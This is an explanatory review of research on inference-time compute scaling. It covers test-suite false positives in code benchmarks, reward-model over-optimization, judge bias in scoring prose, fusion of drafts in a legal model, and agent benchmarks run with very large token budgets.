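The result depends heavily on the tasks with poor tests. For 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks analyzed, less than 90 percent of the programs that passed the tests were correct, and weak models were at a greater disadvantage on those tasks. Some of the failures are also debatable, since the exercises don't always specify what a function should do with unusual input such as an empty list.

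#### Why later successes are less trustworthy

A newly accepted program also becomes more likely to be wrong as sampling continues, even though each sample is independent. Stroebl and colleagues explain this with a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In it, a sampled program is correct 87 percent of the time on the 58 percent of tasks that are easy, and 13 percent of the time on the rest, which are hard. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

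With these rates, the formula gives a limit of 96 percent on easy tasks and 37 percent on hard ones, or 72 percent overall, compared with 56 percent for a single unchecked sample. Most easy tasks soon pass the tests, so hard tasks make up 83 percent of those whose first program failed and 97 percent of those whose first two failed. Almost every program accepted after that is for a hard task and is more likely to be wrong than right.

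This doesn't lower accuracy, because a wrong program scores no worse than an unsolved task. It matters when a hidden bug is worse than having no program. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt has a negative expected value in this simplified model. On the actual HumanEval samples, when the harm of a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the harm was set lower, the best number was sometimes much higher, particularly for Code Llama, and the researchers could not explain the difference between families.

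A wrong answer to a word problem can also do more harm than no answer if someone acts on it, but benchmarks score the two the same. A compute-equivalent gain calculated from those scores leaves out that harm.

#### Stronger models fool the tests more often

Iyengar's later reanalysis of the HumanEval and MBPP samples seems to contradict this. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this rate correlated strongly with ability. The same pattern held for ten models on MBPP and three on CodeContests.

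Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, which is f, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on how many wrong programs the model writes. Suppose a weak model is right 10 percent of the time and has Vicuna's rate of 1.5 percent, a strong model is right 90 percent of the time and has GPT-4o's rate of 31 percent, and every correct program passes. Then 12 percent of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3 percent of the strong model's. The weak model's accuracy is therefore limited to 88 percent, just below the 90 percent that the strong model achieves on its first attempt.

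A likely reason f rises is that a strong model's mistakes are subtle, such as mishandling a rare input, while a weak model's programs often fail on any input. So a false-positive rate measured on one model can't be applied to another. For HumanEval and MBPP, Iyengar used samples that Stroebl and colleagues had released, so only the CodeContests result adds new data, and it covers just three models.

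Iyengar compared wrong mathematics answers from two Llama models and found that, for 16 of 19 reward models, the larger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often. The difference disappeared after he reset the threshold for each generator so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed. This is a partial remedy for verifiers that give scores, but a test suite has no such threshold to adjust.

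### Public examples against the full test suite

CodeContests lets researchers compare incomplete and complete tests on the same programs. Iyengar ran 80,403 distinct programs, from samples that Brown and colleagues had published, on both the public examples, which contestants can see, and the full test suite. No wrong programs passed the public examples for most problems, but many did for a minority of them.

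The gains from sampling therefore largely remained. The table shows the share of problems solved, as judged by the full test suite, when the system submits a random program from those that pass the public examples. The budget is per problem, and one unit is equivalent to one sample from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The system could use that model, the 70-billion-parameter version, Google's Gemma-7B or a mixture.

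| Budget | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9% |
| 16 | 7.1% |
| 64 | 11.0% |
| 256 | 15.3% |

Each fourfold increase adds about four points, with no sign yet of levelling off. Voting on MATH had levelled off by about 100 samples, so a few good examples can make further sampling useful for longer in code than the form of the answer does in mathematics. AlphaCode's gain from sampling, equivalent to more than 100 times the training compute, also relied on such examples.

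Contest problems are a favorable case, though, because problem setters choose examples that make the task clear. Even here, having a test suite isn't enough reason to expect accuracy to match coverage. Iyengar fitted a curve to coverage on a small number of samples and used it to predict accuracy with many more. With real verifiers, those predictions were off by 6 to 24 points.

### Feedback from running the program

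A model can also use a failed test to revise a program instead of discarding it, since the failure can show, for example, which input caused it and how the output differed from the right one. *Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026) compared this use of tests with repeated sampling, giving Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 15 hard programming tasks and a fixed number of tokens for each.

They tried four ways of using the tokens. In the first, the model reasoned for longer before writing one program. In best-of-N, it wrote several programs, and the tests that graded the result also chose among them, so the score equals coverage. In the simple loop, it wrote a program, received the test results and tried again. In the last, also a loop, the same model acted as a reviewer and turned the test results into a list of defects before the next attempt. The figures are averages over three runs, except for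 longer reasoning, which they ran once.

| Tokens per task | Longer reasoning | Best-of-N, perfect selection | Simple loop | Loop with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 57.8% | 62.2% |
| 5,000 | 73.3% | 77.8% | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| 20,000 | 73.3% | 86.7% | 97.8% | 100.0% |

With 1,000 tokens, best-of-N was well ahead, presumably because a loop needs room for at least one revision. With 5,000 or more, both loops beat best-of-N, even though its selection was perfect. Li and Shi argue that no selector can return a program that the model never writes. In a typical repair, they say, the first program mishandles a boundary case, and the model then receives the failing input and the expected output and rewrites only the faulty part. Each round of feedback makes the next program more likely to be correct, so a system that uses feedback between attempts can exceed the coverage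 of independent samples.

The study is small. The gap between 86.7 and 100 percent is two of 15 tasks, and repeating the runs doesn't add more tasks. Longer reasoning also reached 86.7 percent in a separate run that gave more of the budget to thinking. On 32 further tasks, the loop with a reviewer solved all 32, but Li and Shi compared it only with a single attempt, which solved 29. A coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

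It is also weak evidence about missing tests, because the loops had access to the same tests that graded them. One of Li and Shi's side experiments is more relevant. A reviewer given only the code raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 13, and one also given the test failures raised it from 11 to 14 while using well under half as many tokens. Adding a linter, a tool that inspects code without running it, did not improve the code-only review. Each figure comes from one run. The system also keeps whichever version scores best, so the tests helped choose the final program even when the reviewer didn't have access to them.

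When the tests are incomplete, a loop that stops at the first passing program can still accept a wrong one, but feedback can change the values in the formula. If it raises p, the share of correct programs, from 10 to 50 percent while t stays at 0.9 and f at 0.1, the chance that an accepted program is correct rises from 50 to 90 percent. However, revision may also raise f, because a model that repairs only the reported failure produces wrong programs that fit the tests more closely. If f rose to 0.5, the same improvement in p would bring that chance to only 64 percent.

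## Writing and other answers with no single correct version

Even without a test suite, programmers mostly agree on what a correct program would do. But two editors who read four drafts of an obituary may agree that one is bad and disagree about which is best, without either being wrong. This disagreement makes inference-time gains hard to obtain, because a system that has written several drafts has no reliable way to choose among them. It also makes gains hard to measure, because a researcher checking whether the choice helped has to rely on another judge, human or machine, with its own preferences and errors.

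Readers still agree substantially on the quality of open-ended answers. When Ahmed and Elafifi checked the judge in their study of voting, the two researchers who scored 100 such answers ranked them similarly, with a correlation of 0.73. Scores from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a second judge from the Llama family had a lower correlation of 0.60 over a larger set of 480 answers.

### Scoring a draft with the judge that chose it

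Suppose a model writes 16 drafts of a letter, all equally good. A judge scores each one from 1 to 10, and the scores vary with a standard deviation of half a point for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a preference for bullet points. The highest of the 16 scores will be about 0.9 points above the average. If a researcher uses the same judge to pick the draft and to measure the improvement, they will find a gain of about 0.9 points, although the chosen letter is no better than the others. Having the same judge score the letter again won't reveal the mistake if the judge's preferences are fixed.

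Adding a second judge removes only the errors that the two judges don't share. Suppose each judge's score is the sum of a draft's quality, a preference that both judges have, and an error specific to that judge, and these three vary equally from draft to draft. If the draft that the first judge scores highest is 3 points above average, then on average 1 point is quality, 1 is the shared preference and 1 is the first judge's own error. The second judge will, on average, score that draft 2 points above average, which is twice the real improvement in quality. Language models trained on similar text, or on one another's output, could easily share such preferences.

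The same problem affects headroom, the difference between the expected quality of one draft and the quality of the best draft in the pool. An answer key shows whether a pool of math solutions contains a correct one, but the "best" prose draft is whichever one the judge scores highest. The 16 equally good letters would appear to have 0.9 points of headroom, and 100 such letters 1.25. Lucky guesses inflate coverage on multiple-choice exams in much the same way.

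Ahmed and Elafifi avoided this circularity by not using their judge to select answers, and voting then added at most 0.30 points on open-ended text. A selector that scores quality might do better than a vote, and the usual candidate is a reward model trained on people's comparisons.

### How far a reward model can be pushed

Measuring how well a reward model's choices hold up as N grows would take a very large number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which decided 100,000 comparisons between responses. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of those comparisons. Each smaller model picked the best of N responses, and the gold model scored the pick.

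As N grew, the smaller model's score for its own pick kept rising. The gold score rose at first and later fell, a pattern called over-optimization. For best-of-N, the gold score's improvement over a single response followed

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N).

The square of d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection shifts the responses from what the model would otherwise write. For best-of-N, this divergence depends only on N. The constant α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β determines how strongly the reward model's errors counteract that rise. Quality peaks when d equals α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed it in an experiment with N up to 60,000.

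The table uses made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve. For simplicity, it also assumes that the selecting model's score rises in proportion to d, although Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted those scores well.

| N | Gain on the selecting model's scale | Gain on the gold scale |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
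| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks here when the response is chosen from about 150. The response chosen from 60,000 is about as good as the one chosen from four, although its score has risen four times as much.

Random error alone would produce a gap between score and quality but no decline in quality. If a score is the sum of quality and an independent, normally distributed error, a fixed share of every extra point reflects better quality. That share is one half when quality and error have equal variances, however large N becomes. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must follow some other distribution or that another mechanism is involved. For example, a huge pool may contain responses that are unlike anything in the reward model's training data and that the model badly overrates.

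Over-optimization also happens in mathematics. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy declined beyond about 400 solutions. They could see the decline immediately because they had an answer key, whereas someone using a reward model to pick cover letters would see only that the scores kept rising.

The curve may overstate the gains for real readers. The gold model and the smaller ones all used the GPT-3 architecture, so they may share biases that people don't have. The gold model was also perfectly consistent, always picking the response it scored higher, while people contradict themselves and one another.

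#### What scarce labels cost

A larger set of comparisons produces a better reward model, and comparisons of prose are expensive. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much this matters. They proved that, in a simplified model of selection, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence, d² in the formula above. For large N, K is about ln N − 1. Drawing more responses therefore stops paying once ln N is well past ln M, and collecting more comparisons doesn't help a system that draws only a few responses. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people, and they trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on as many as 300,000 of its comparisons. The formula fitted the results closely, with R² between 97 and 99 percent.

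Because logarithms grow slowly, the formula implies that a shortage of labels reduces the maximum gain only modestly. If one domain had 750,000 comparisons, the same as the number of labelled solutions Cobbe and colleagues had, and another had 7,500, the maximum gain in the second would be only about a fifth smaller. By this formula, the price of labels can't by itself explain a large difference between mathematics and prose.

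The simplified model assumes that each response has a single true quality and that labels differ from it only by random error. If half of the readers want a formal letter and half want a friendly one, more comparisons give a more precise estimate of the average preference, but that average may suit neither group.

### Choosing and merging drafts in law, tax and finance

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that Thomson Reuters made by further training an open model, Qwen3.5-397B. To find the best way to use inference compute on open-ended professional tasks, the researchers compared several methods at equal token budgets. The best draft in the pool improved steadily as the pool grew. A separate paper, *Test-Time Scaling in the Wild* (2026), reports that selecting a draft with a reward model recovered about 15 percent of the headroom, while fusion, in which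 the model reads all the drafts and writes a new answer, recovered about 40 percent. Three of the four researchers who wrote that paper also worked on Thomson.

If quality and reward-model scores are jointly normal, the share of headroom that a selector recovers equals their correlation, regardless of the number of drafts. The 15 percent recovery would then correspond to a correlation of 0.15, which is consistent with Chen, Parker and colleagues' report that scores correlated only weakly with quality.

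Reward models have done just as badly in mathematics. In experiments by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, the top-ranked reward model recovered about 1 percent of the gap on MATH-500 and 18 percent on hard science questions. In mathematics, however, a plain vote recovered 24 percent and a combination of 33 verifiers recovered 75 percent. Open-ended tasks may suffer more from the lack of good alternatives to a single reward model than from reward models being worse at judging prose.

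Some of the headroom may come from scoring errors, which would also make the best draft seem to improve as the pool grows, as with the 16 equally good letters. If so, the reward model recovered more than 15 percent of the real headroom.

#### Fusion by benchmark

Chen, Parker and colleagues settled on a method for Thomson that generates three drafts and then makes one further call to turn them into a final answer, which they count as N = 4. In that last call, the model receives each draft and the reasoning behind it. Unlike a method that selects one of the drafts, this fusion step writes a new answer, so it can in principle produce one better than any of them.

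| Benchmark | One answer | Fusion | Gain in points | Run by an outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax Eval v3 | 44.04 | 52.81 | 8.77 | Yes |
| Legal Research Bench | 73.37 | 78.58 | 5.21 | Yes |
| FAB v2, finance | 38.96 | 42.08 | 3.12 | Yes |
| Contract Scrub, contract review | 56.29 | 58.69 | 2.39 | No |
| Academic legal benchmarks | 68.42 | 70.70 | 2.28 | No |
| Diverse Queries, law | 89.21 | 91.07 | 1.86 | No |
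| Long documents | 72.99 | 74.77 | 1.78 | No |
| Factuality | 73.69 | 75.12 | 1.42 | No |

This is a company's report on its own product, which is a reason for caution. But an outside firm, Vals AI, ran the tests that showed the three largest gains, so the company's own grading can't explain them.

The results provide little evidence about creative writing or essays. Two of the three academic legal tests are multiple-choice exams, and much of the rest concerns questions of fact or law on which experts would largely agree. Chen, Parker and colleagues also tested Thomson on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 long-form writing tasks scored by a model judge, but without fusion. The table is therefore better evidence for gains on long answers than for gains on tasks where people disagree about what a good answer is.

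The gains also ran out quickly. The researchers tested different values of N on five groups of benchmarks, and doubling N from 4 to 8 left scores flat or lower on four of them. Gains from voting on word problems usually level off later, but this may be partly because voting only requires counting the extra answers, while fusion requires the model to read and reconcile them.

Fusion helped the less well-trained model more. Averaged over four groups of benchmarks, it added 6.1 points to the original Qwen model's score and 2.0 points to Thomson's. Thomson scored 71.9 with a single answer, slightly more than the Qwen model's 71.2 with fusion, at about a quarter of the cost per question. Gao and colleagues also found that a larger model gained less from best-of-N than a smaller one. A gain measured on one model may therefore shrink as training improves, in prose as well as in word problems.

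### Drafts that complement each other and drafts that compete

Whether merging helps seems to depend on how the drafts differ. Suppose three drafts of a legal memo each cite a relevant case that the others miss. A merged memo can cite all three cases. But if one draft of a medical opinion diagnoses pneumonia and another heart failure, merging them doesn't improve the diagnosis, and the model has to choose the correct one.

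*To aggregate or Not to Aggregate?* (2026) reports this pattern across several fields. It measures how much of the headroom between one attempt and eight a model could recover by combining its own attempts. The average was 48 percent for structured reasoning, which included mathematical proofs, and 57 percent for knowledge and research questions where the model could use tools to gather evidence. It was only 21 percent for medical reasoning without tools, even though the headroom was similar.

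Giving the model tools improved its medical answers, but combining its attempts still helped little. According to the paper, this was because the attempts usually contained competing interpretations of a case. Attempts at a proof or a search were more likely to contain partial progress that the model could combine.

So combining answers worked better in mathematics than in medicine here, but not as well as in tool-assisted research. The form of the answer can't explain this order, because the model combined proofs more successfully than diagnoses even though a proof takes pages and a diagnosis takes a few words. Proofs also benefited most from several rounds of combining, while in tool-assisted research a single round produced most of the gain with less compute.

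The contrast in medicine isn't purely between questions with and without correct answers, since measuring headroom required some way to grade each attempt. A case can have a correct diagnosis that the available evidence doesn't settle. Further drafts then repeat the same uncertainty, and new evidence, such as a blood test, would help more.

### Translation and reports on data

Translation falls between open-ended writing and problems with one exact answer. A sentence usually has several good translations, but bilingual readers agree on many errors, and researchers can compare a translation with a professional's. Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, tested 12 reasoning models on texts ranging from novels to biomedical abstracts. They varied how much each model reasoned before translating, instead of drawing more samples. They scored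 the results with automatic metrics and a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Most general-purpose models improved slightly when they could use about 100 tokens for reasoning, and hardly improved further with up to 2,000. Switching xAI's Grok-3-Mini from low to high effort lowered its average score by 0.06 points on a 100-point scale when the judge had a reference translation, and raised it by 0.03 when the judge didn't. Some types of sentences showed larger changes. With the reference, the score rose by 0.45 points on sentences with ambiguous words and fell by 0.78 on one set of sentences with ambiguous grammar.

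Li and colleagues made models continue after they were ready to stop by inserting the word "wait" once. This lowered 55 of the 64 scores, which covered eight models, four measures and two token limits.

More reasoning did help in two situations. Models trained on literary translation improved as their reasoning increased to about 500 tokens on the kind of text they had trained on, though not reliably on other literary texts. Models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters also improved their own translations when they had 500 or 1,000 tokens to reason about the changes. Without those tokens, their revisions were often no better than the originals, and sometimes worse. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, improved its translations without extra reasoning, and the smallest showed no clear trend.

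The revision experiment came close to the circularity described earlier. In one version, the model received a quality score for its draft, based on ratings from the same Gemini judge that would grade the revision. Part of the score also depended on the reference translation, which a working translator wouldn't have. But once the models had tokens for reasoning, they did about as well without the score, so access to it doesn't explain the improvement.

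These results could mean that inference-time compute helps less where there is no single correct answer. They could also mean that the metrics and the judge are poor at detecting small improvements in style. The revision finding is some evidence against the second explanation, because the same judge did detect improvements there.

Another intermediate case is a system of language-model agents that turns a dataset into charts and a written report. Its developers built a model judge whose rankings agreed with those of human experts at a Kendall's τ of 0.55, which means they ordered about 78 percent of pairs the same way if there were no ties. Judges for each stage discarded weak candidates early, and the average score rose from 61.64 to 65.86. Total compute stayed the same, so the 4.2-point gain came from allocating compute better rather than using more. Because judges also selected the candidates,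 some of the gain may reflect preferences they share with the final scorer.

### Whether rubrics, better judges and fusion will close the gap

One argument for expecting prose to catch up is that the reward models in these studies give one number for a whole text, whereas a rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions that are easier to agree on. Chen, Parker and colleagues describe such a method for legal answers. It starts from an expert's model answer and separates the points that a good response must contain from those that would strengthen it. One score is the share of required points that a response covers, and another is the share of its claims that are relevant and supported. They found that a single overall mark from a model judge correlated only weakly with experts' views.

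In one example, a fired employee has sued a former employer for defamation over a bad reference. The response must state that an opinion can still be grounds for a suit if it implies facts the listener doesn't know. Checking whether a response includes this point is almost as easy as checking a number, so a rubric can give long answers some of the convenience of word problems.

A rubric based on an expert's model answer is an answer key. Researchers can use one to grade a benchmark, but a system answering a new question has to write its own rubric. A model that doesn't know about implied facts will leave them out of both its drafts and its rubric, just as a model that misreads a programming task can make the same mistake in its programs and its tests.

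Rubrics also tend to leave out qualities people disagree about. For long research reports, Chen, Parker and colleagues asked experts which qualities mattered most and used the answers to weight the overall score, giving about 40 percent to completeness and 35 percent to factual accuracy. They excluded conciseness and ease of understanding as too subjective, although the experts consistently criticized every model for wordiness. Under such a score, merging three drafts could add required points with no penalty for the extra length. Readers of a short story may care mostly about the excluded qualities.

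Optimizing for a rubric can also improve performance on the easy criteria first. While training the smaller version of Thomson, the researchers rewarded claims with citations that supported them. The share of supported claims rose from 47 to 65 percent. Claims without a citation fell from 13 percent of the total to about 1 percent, but claims with irrelevant citations fell only from 19 to 14 percent. This happened in training, but best-of-N with the same criteria would also favor drafts that meet the easiest ones.

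#### A test that would settle it

A convincing test of whether the gap had closed would ask people to compare an answer that used extra inference compute with a single answer from the same model, without telling them which is which. Better scores from a model judge wouldn't be enough. Repeating the comparison at several values of N would show whether the improvement continues or the selector has started to over-optimize.

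Blind comparison of answers by experts is feasible. Chen, Parker and colleagues had 35 legal editors write 3,035 questions, most of them about law, and compare pairs of answers without knowing which systems had produced them. The editors compared Thomson with rival systems and with versions of itself that had fewer tools, but they didn't compare answers with and without fusion.

The test would need to be fairly large. If the quality of drafts is normally distributed, the best of four would beat a new single draft 80 percent of the time. A selector that achieved 15 percent of the quality gain from perfect selection would win about 54 percent of the time, and reliably distinguishing that from chance would take roughly 1,000 comparisons. An improvement equal to 40 percent of that gain would win about 61 percent of the time. These figures assume that readers always recognize the better text,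 so real preferences would be closer to even.

Pairwise comparisons also allow gains in different domains to be measured on the same scale. A gain of 0.3 points on a judge's ten-point scale can't be compared directly with an 18-point gain in accuracy, but net preference, the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost, can be calculated for both. If two systems answer the same word problems, one wins whenever it is right and the other is wrong, so its net preference equals its advantage in accuracy. An 18-point gain in accuracy is therefore a net preference of 18 points, while winning 54 percent of essay comparisons and losing 46 percent is a net preference of 8 points.

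Even this measure counts every win equally. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one can matter a great deal, while a reader may only slightly prefer one essay to another. The editors who compared legal answers also recorded whether they would use each one. If extra compute increased the share of drafts that a lawyer would send to a client unchanged, that gain would be more like getting more word problems right.

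## Agentic tasks, where attempts are long and change their surroundings

An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and decides what to do next. To rebook a cancelled flight, it might search for seats, compare fares, enter passport details and pay. A complete attempt, called a run, changes the booking, so generating many attempts and keeping the best one is harder than when the output is only text.

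Runs are also expensive. The solution to a grade-school word problem takes a few hundred tokens at most, but an agent can use millions, partly because the model reprocesses its whole history at each step. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, estimate that giving five models several attempts at each of about 500 tasks cost almost $30,000 at list prices.

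Voting is hard to apply to agentic tasks, because two successful runs may not share a single action. A system could compare the runs' final states instead, so that two runs that booked the same seat would agree even if they took different steps. But someone has to decide which parts of the final state matter, and these differ from task to task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did not use voting in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, because they saw no well-defined rule that would suit all their benchmarks.

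Some actions can't be undone. Ten attempts at rebooking a flight could buy ten tickets. Suppose that a run succeeds 60 percent of the time, fails harmlessly 30 percent of the time and does lasting damage the other 10 percent. If the agent can retry after each harmless failure, it eventually succeeds with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86 percent, and does damage the rest of the time. Ten runs in parallel would include at least one damaging run 65 percent of the time, and no selector could prevent the damage, because it happens before selection. Coverage doesn't measure this damage. Software benchmarks avoid the problem by giving every run its own disposable copy of the environment, which isn't possible with a real bank account. A system could prepare several plans and choose one before paying, but sampling would then help only with the planning.

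Errors also accumulate. If each of 100 steps has a 99 percent chance of going right, and a single mistake ruins the run, the agent succeeds only 37 percent of the time. But an agent often learns of its mistakes from an error message or a page that looks wrong, while a model solving a word problem gets no such signal. If the agent noticed and repaired half of its mistakes, its success rate would rise to 61 percent, about what it would reach with a second independent run and a perfect selector to choose between the two.

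### Seven benchmarks with much larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested how much agents improve when they can use many more tokens than usual. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also included earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, bringing the total to 12 models.

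Each run had a limit of 5 million to 100 million tokens. When a run's history grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. In the five main benchmarks, the model could submit up to 999 answers per run. One condition confirmed only that each answer had been saved, and the other reported whether it was correct. A second model ended the run if at least three submissions in a row were equivalent. Every tested model made five runs per task in each condition.

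The model can use tools in three of the five main benchmarks. Terminal-Bench contains command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro contains problems in real software, and FrontierMath contains research-level math problems for which the model can write and run code. The model has no tools in the other two. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions with short answers, and HealthBench contains medical conversations that a model judge scores against doctors' rubrics.

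The table compares the score at the full budget with the score at the largest budget other evaluators typically use. Both scores are averaged over models and the two conditions. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget | Full budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
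| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Extra compute raised scores on mathematics and exam questions but hardly at all on software, where typical budgets were already large. The full budget for Terminal-Bench was only 1.4 times the typical one, compared with 78 times for Humanity's Last Exam. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain on Terminal-Bench is close to that on FrontierMath. Extrapolating from a 40 percent increase to a tenfold one is crude, but all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench when they reached the limit. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench gained little, whether measured in points or per tenfold increase.

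The mathematics figure is also uncertain. With 12 tasks, a gain of 11.7 points is less than one and a half tasks, and the margin of 11 points suggests that models differed widely. The problems come from FrontierMath's public set, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

#### Cyber tasks

The cyber results are harder to reconcile with the idea that word problems show unusually large inference-time gains. One of the two benchmarks has 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent must break into a system and retrieve a secret string. All ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens per run. The other benchmark, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview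 had levelled off after completing most of the steps.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as "still improving" if its slope was above one point per tenfold increase in budget, measured over the last doubling of the budget. This is a low bar, because with 71 challenges and five runs each, two more successful runs out of 355 would be enough. The result is still informative because all ten models met it.

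These tasks have no short answer to vote on, but success is clear because an agent that has the secret string has broken in. The agents also learned from the test when they had succeeded. A real attacker would usually learn this from the stolen data, so the feedback is more realistic here than it would be in an exam.

### Revising an answer with and without feedback

The gains above are based on each run's best submission, even in the condition without feedback. A model that gives a dozen different answers to an exam question gets full marks if one is correct, although a user could not tell which answer to believe. McFadyen and colleagues also measured how much models improved from their first submission to their best.

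| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |

Correctness feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark most like word problems. The model has no tools there, so being told that an answer is wrong is the only new information it receives. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, where the model can run code and see the result, feedback did not significantly raise the chance of eventual success, perhaps because the environment already provides some of the same information.

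A deployed system could keep only some of these gains. McFadyen and colleagues report that scores on most benchmarks fell when they graded only the first or last submission. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro they found no drop, because models kept a correct patch once they had written one. That finding can apply only to the last submission, since the table shows a gain of 12.7 points after the first. So a system that submitted its final patch would apparently keep the whole gain, without a selector or an answer key. If the model expected another chance, its first patch may have been hasty, and the gain over a careful single attempt would then be smaller.

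On SWE-Bench Pro, doubling an already large budget barely improved results, but models gained a lot from revising the patch a few times. They made 90 percent of that improvement within three or four submissions.

### One long run or ten short ones

The same study compared one run that used the full budget with ten independent runs that each used a tenth of it. The score for the ten runs is coverage, so it assumes a perfect selector.

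| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Difference in points | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 23–30 million |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | About 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | About 23,000 |

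Independent attempts helped much more on the two benchmarks without tools. This supports part of the claim about word problems, since sampling many complete answers works best when each answer is short and starts from scratch. An agent repairing software has to read the code first, and ten short runs repeat that work ten times. But FrontierMath, which tests hard mathematics with tools, gained exactly as little as SWE-Bench Pro, so the length of an attempt seems to matter more than the subject.

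The HealthBench figure is probably too high. For this comparison, McFadyen and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it scored above 0.38, the median. When they compared the judge with two stronger ones, its errors had a standard deviation of 0.24 and were about as often too high as too low. They argue that such errors cancel out on average, which works for an average score, but the best of ten runs tends to be one that the judge scored too high. If ten answers all deserved 0.20 and the judge's errors were independent, each answer would have a 23 percent chance of passing, and there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one passed. Errors on the same question are partly shared, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. The judge for Humanity's Last Exam almost never accepted a wrong answer, so that gain is more trustworthy.

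Newer models gained less from parallel runs on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. In the capture-the-flag challenges, by contrast, newer models gained more from each increase in the length of a run. The estimated gain from inference-time compute can therefore rise or fall with the next model, depending on whether the compute is used for parallel runs or longer ones.

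#### A yardstick for long runs

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) works out when an agent should stop and start again. It uses 14 problems that a program can score on a continuous scale, such as packing shapes tightly or making code run faster on a graphics chip. The agent can submit any number of times and its best score counts, so choosing among its submissions is trivial, as it was for routes in the traveling salesman problem.

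They compared agents with simple repeated sampling, for which there is an exact result. Take n independent attempts and another m, and suppose that no two scores tie. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is in the first group with probability n/(n + m). With a perfect scorer, the best of ten attempts therefore beats a single new attempt ten times in eleven. Those odds of ten to one correspond to 400 points in Elo, the rating system used in chess, so every tenfold increase in the number of attempts adds 400 points, whatever the task. Domains can still differ in how much better the winner is, and in how close a real scorer comes to a perfect one.

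Four commercial agents, given up to 100 million tokens per session, at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens in several cases. By the largest budgets, all four were gaining less than that when the results were pooled. Past that point, more tokens still help, but spending them on a fresh start would help more. On one packing problem, Liu and colleagues divided 100 million tokens among three sessions. This scored 264 points higher than one long session and 355 higher than ten short ones, so it would win about 82 and 89 percent of comparisons, respectively. The strongest human contestants in programming contests with similar scoring kept improving for days and overtook the agents, so the agents still had room to improve.

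### When a longer run lowers the score

Results for long runs are less favorable on General AgentBench, the benchmark behind the $30,000 estimate. It combines 496 tasks in search, coding, tool use and reasoning, and gives the agent the tools for all of them at once, as a general assistant would have. The tool-use tasks include simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The reasoning tasks are mathematical questions about long documents.

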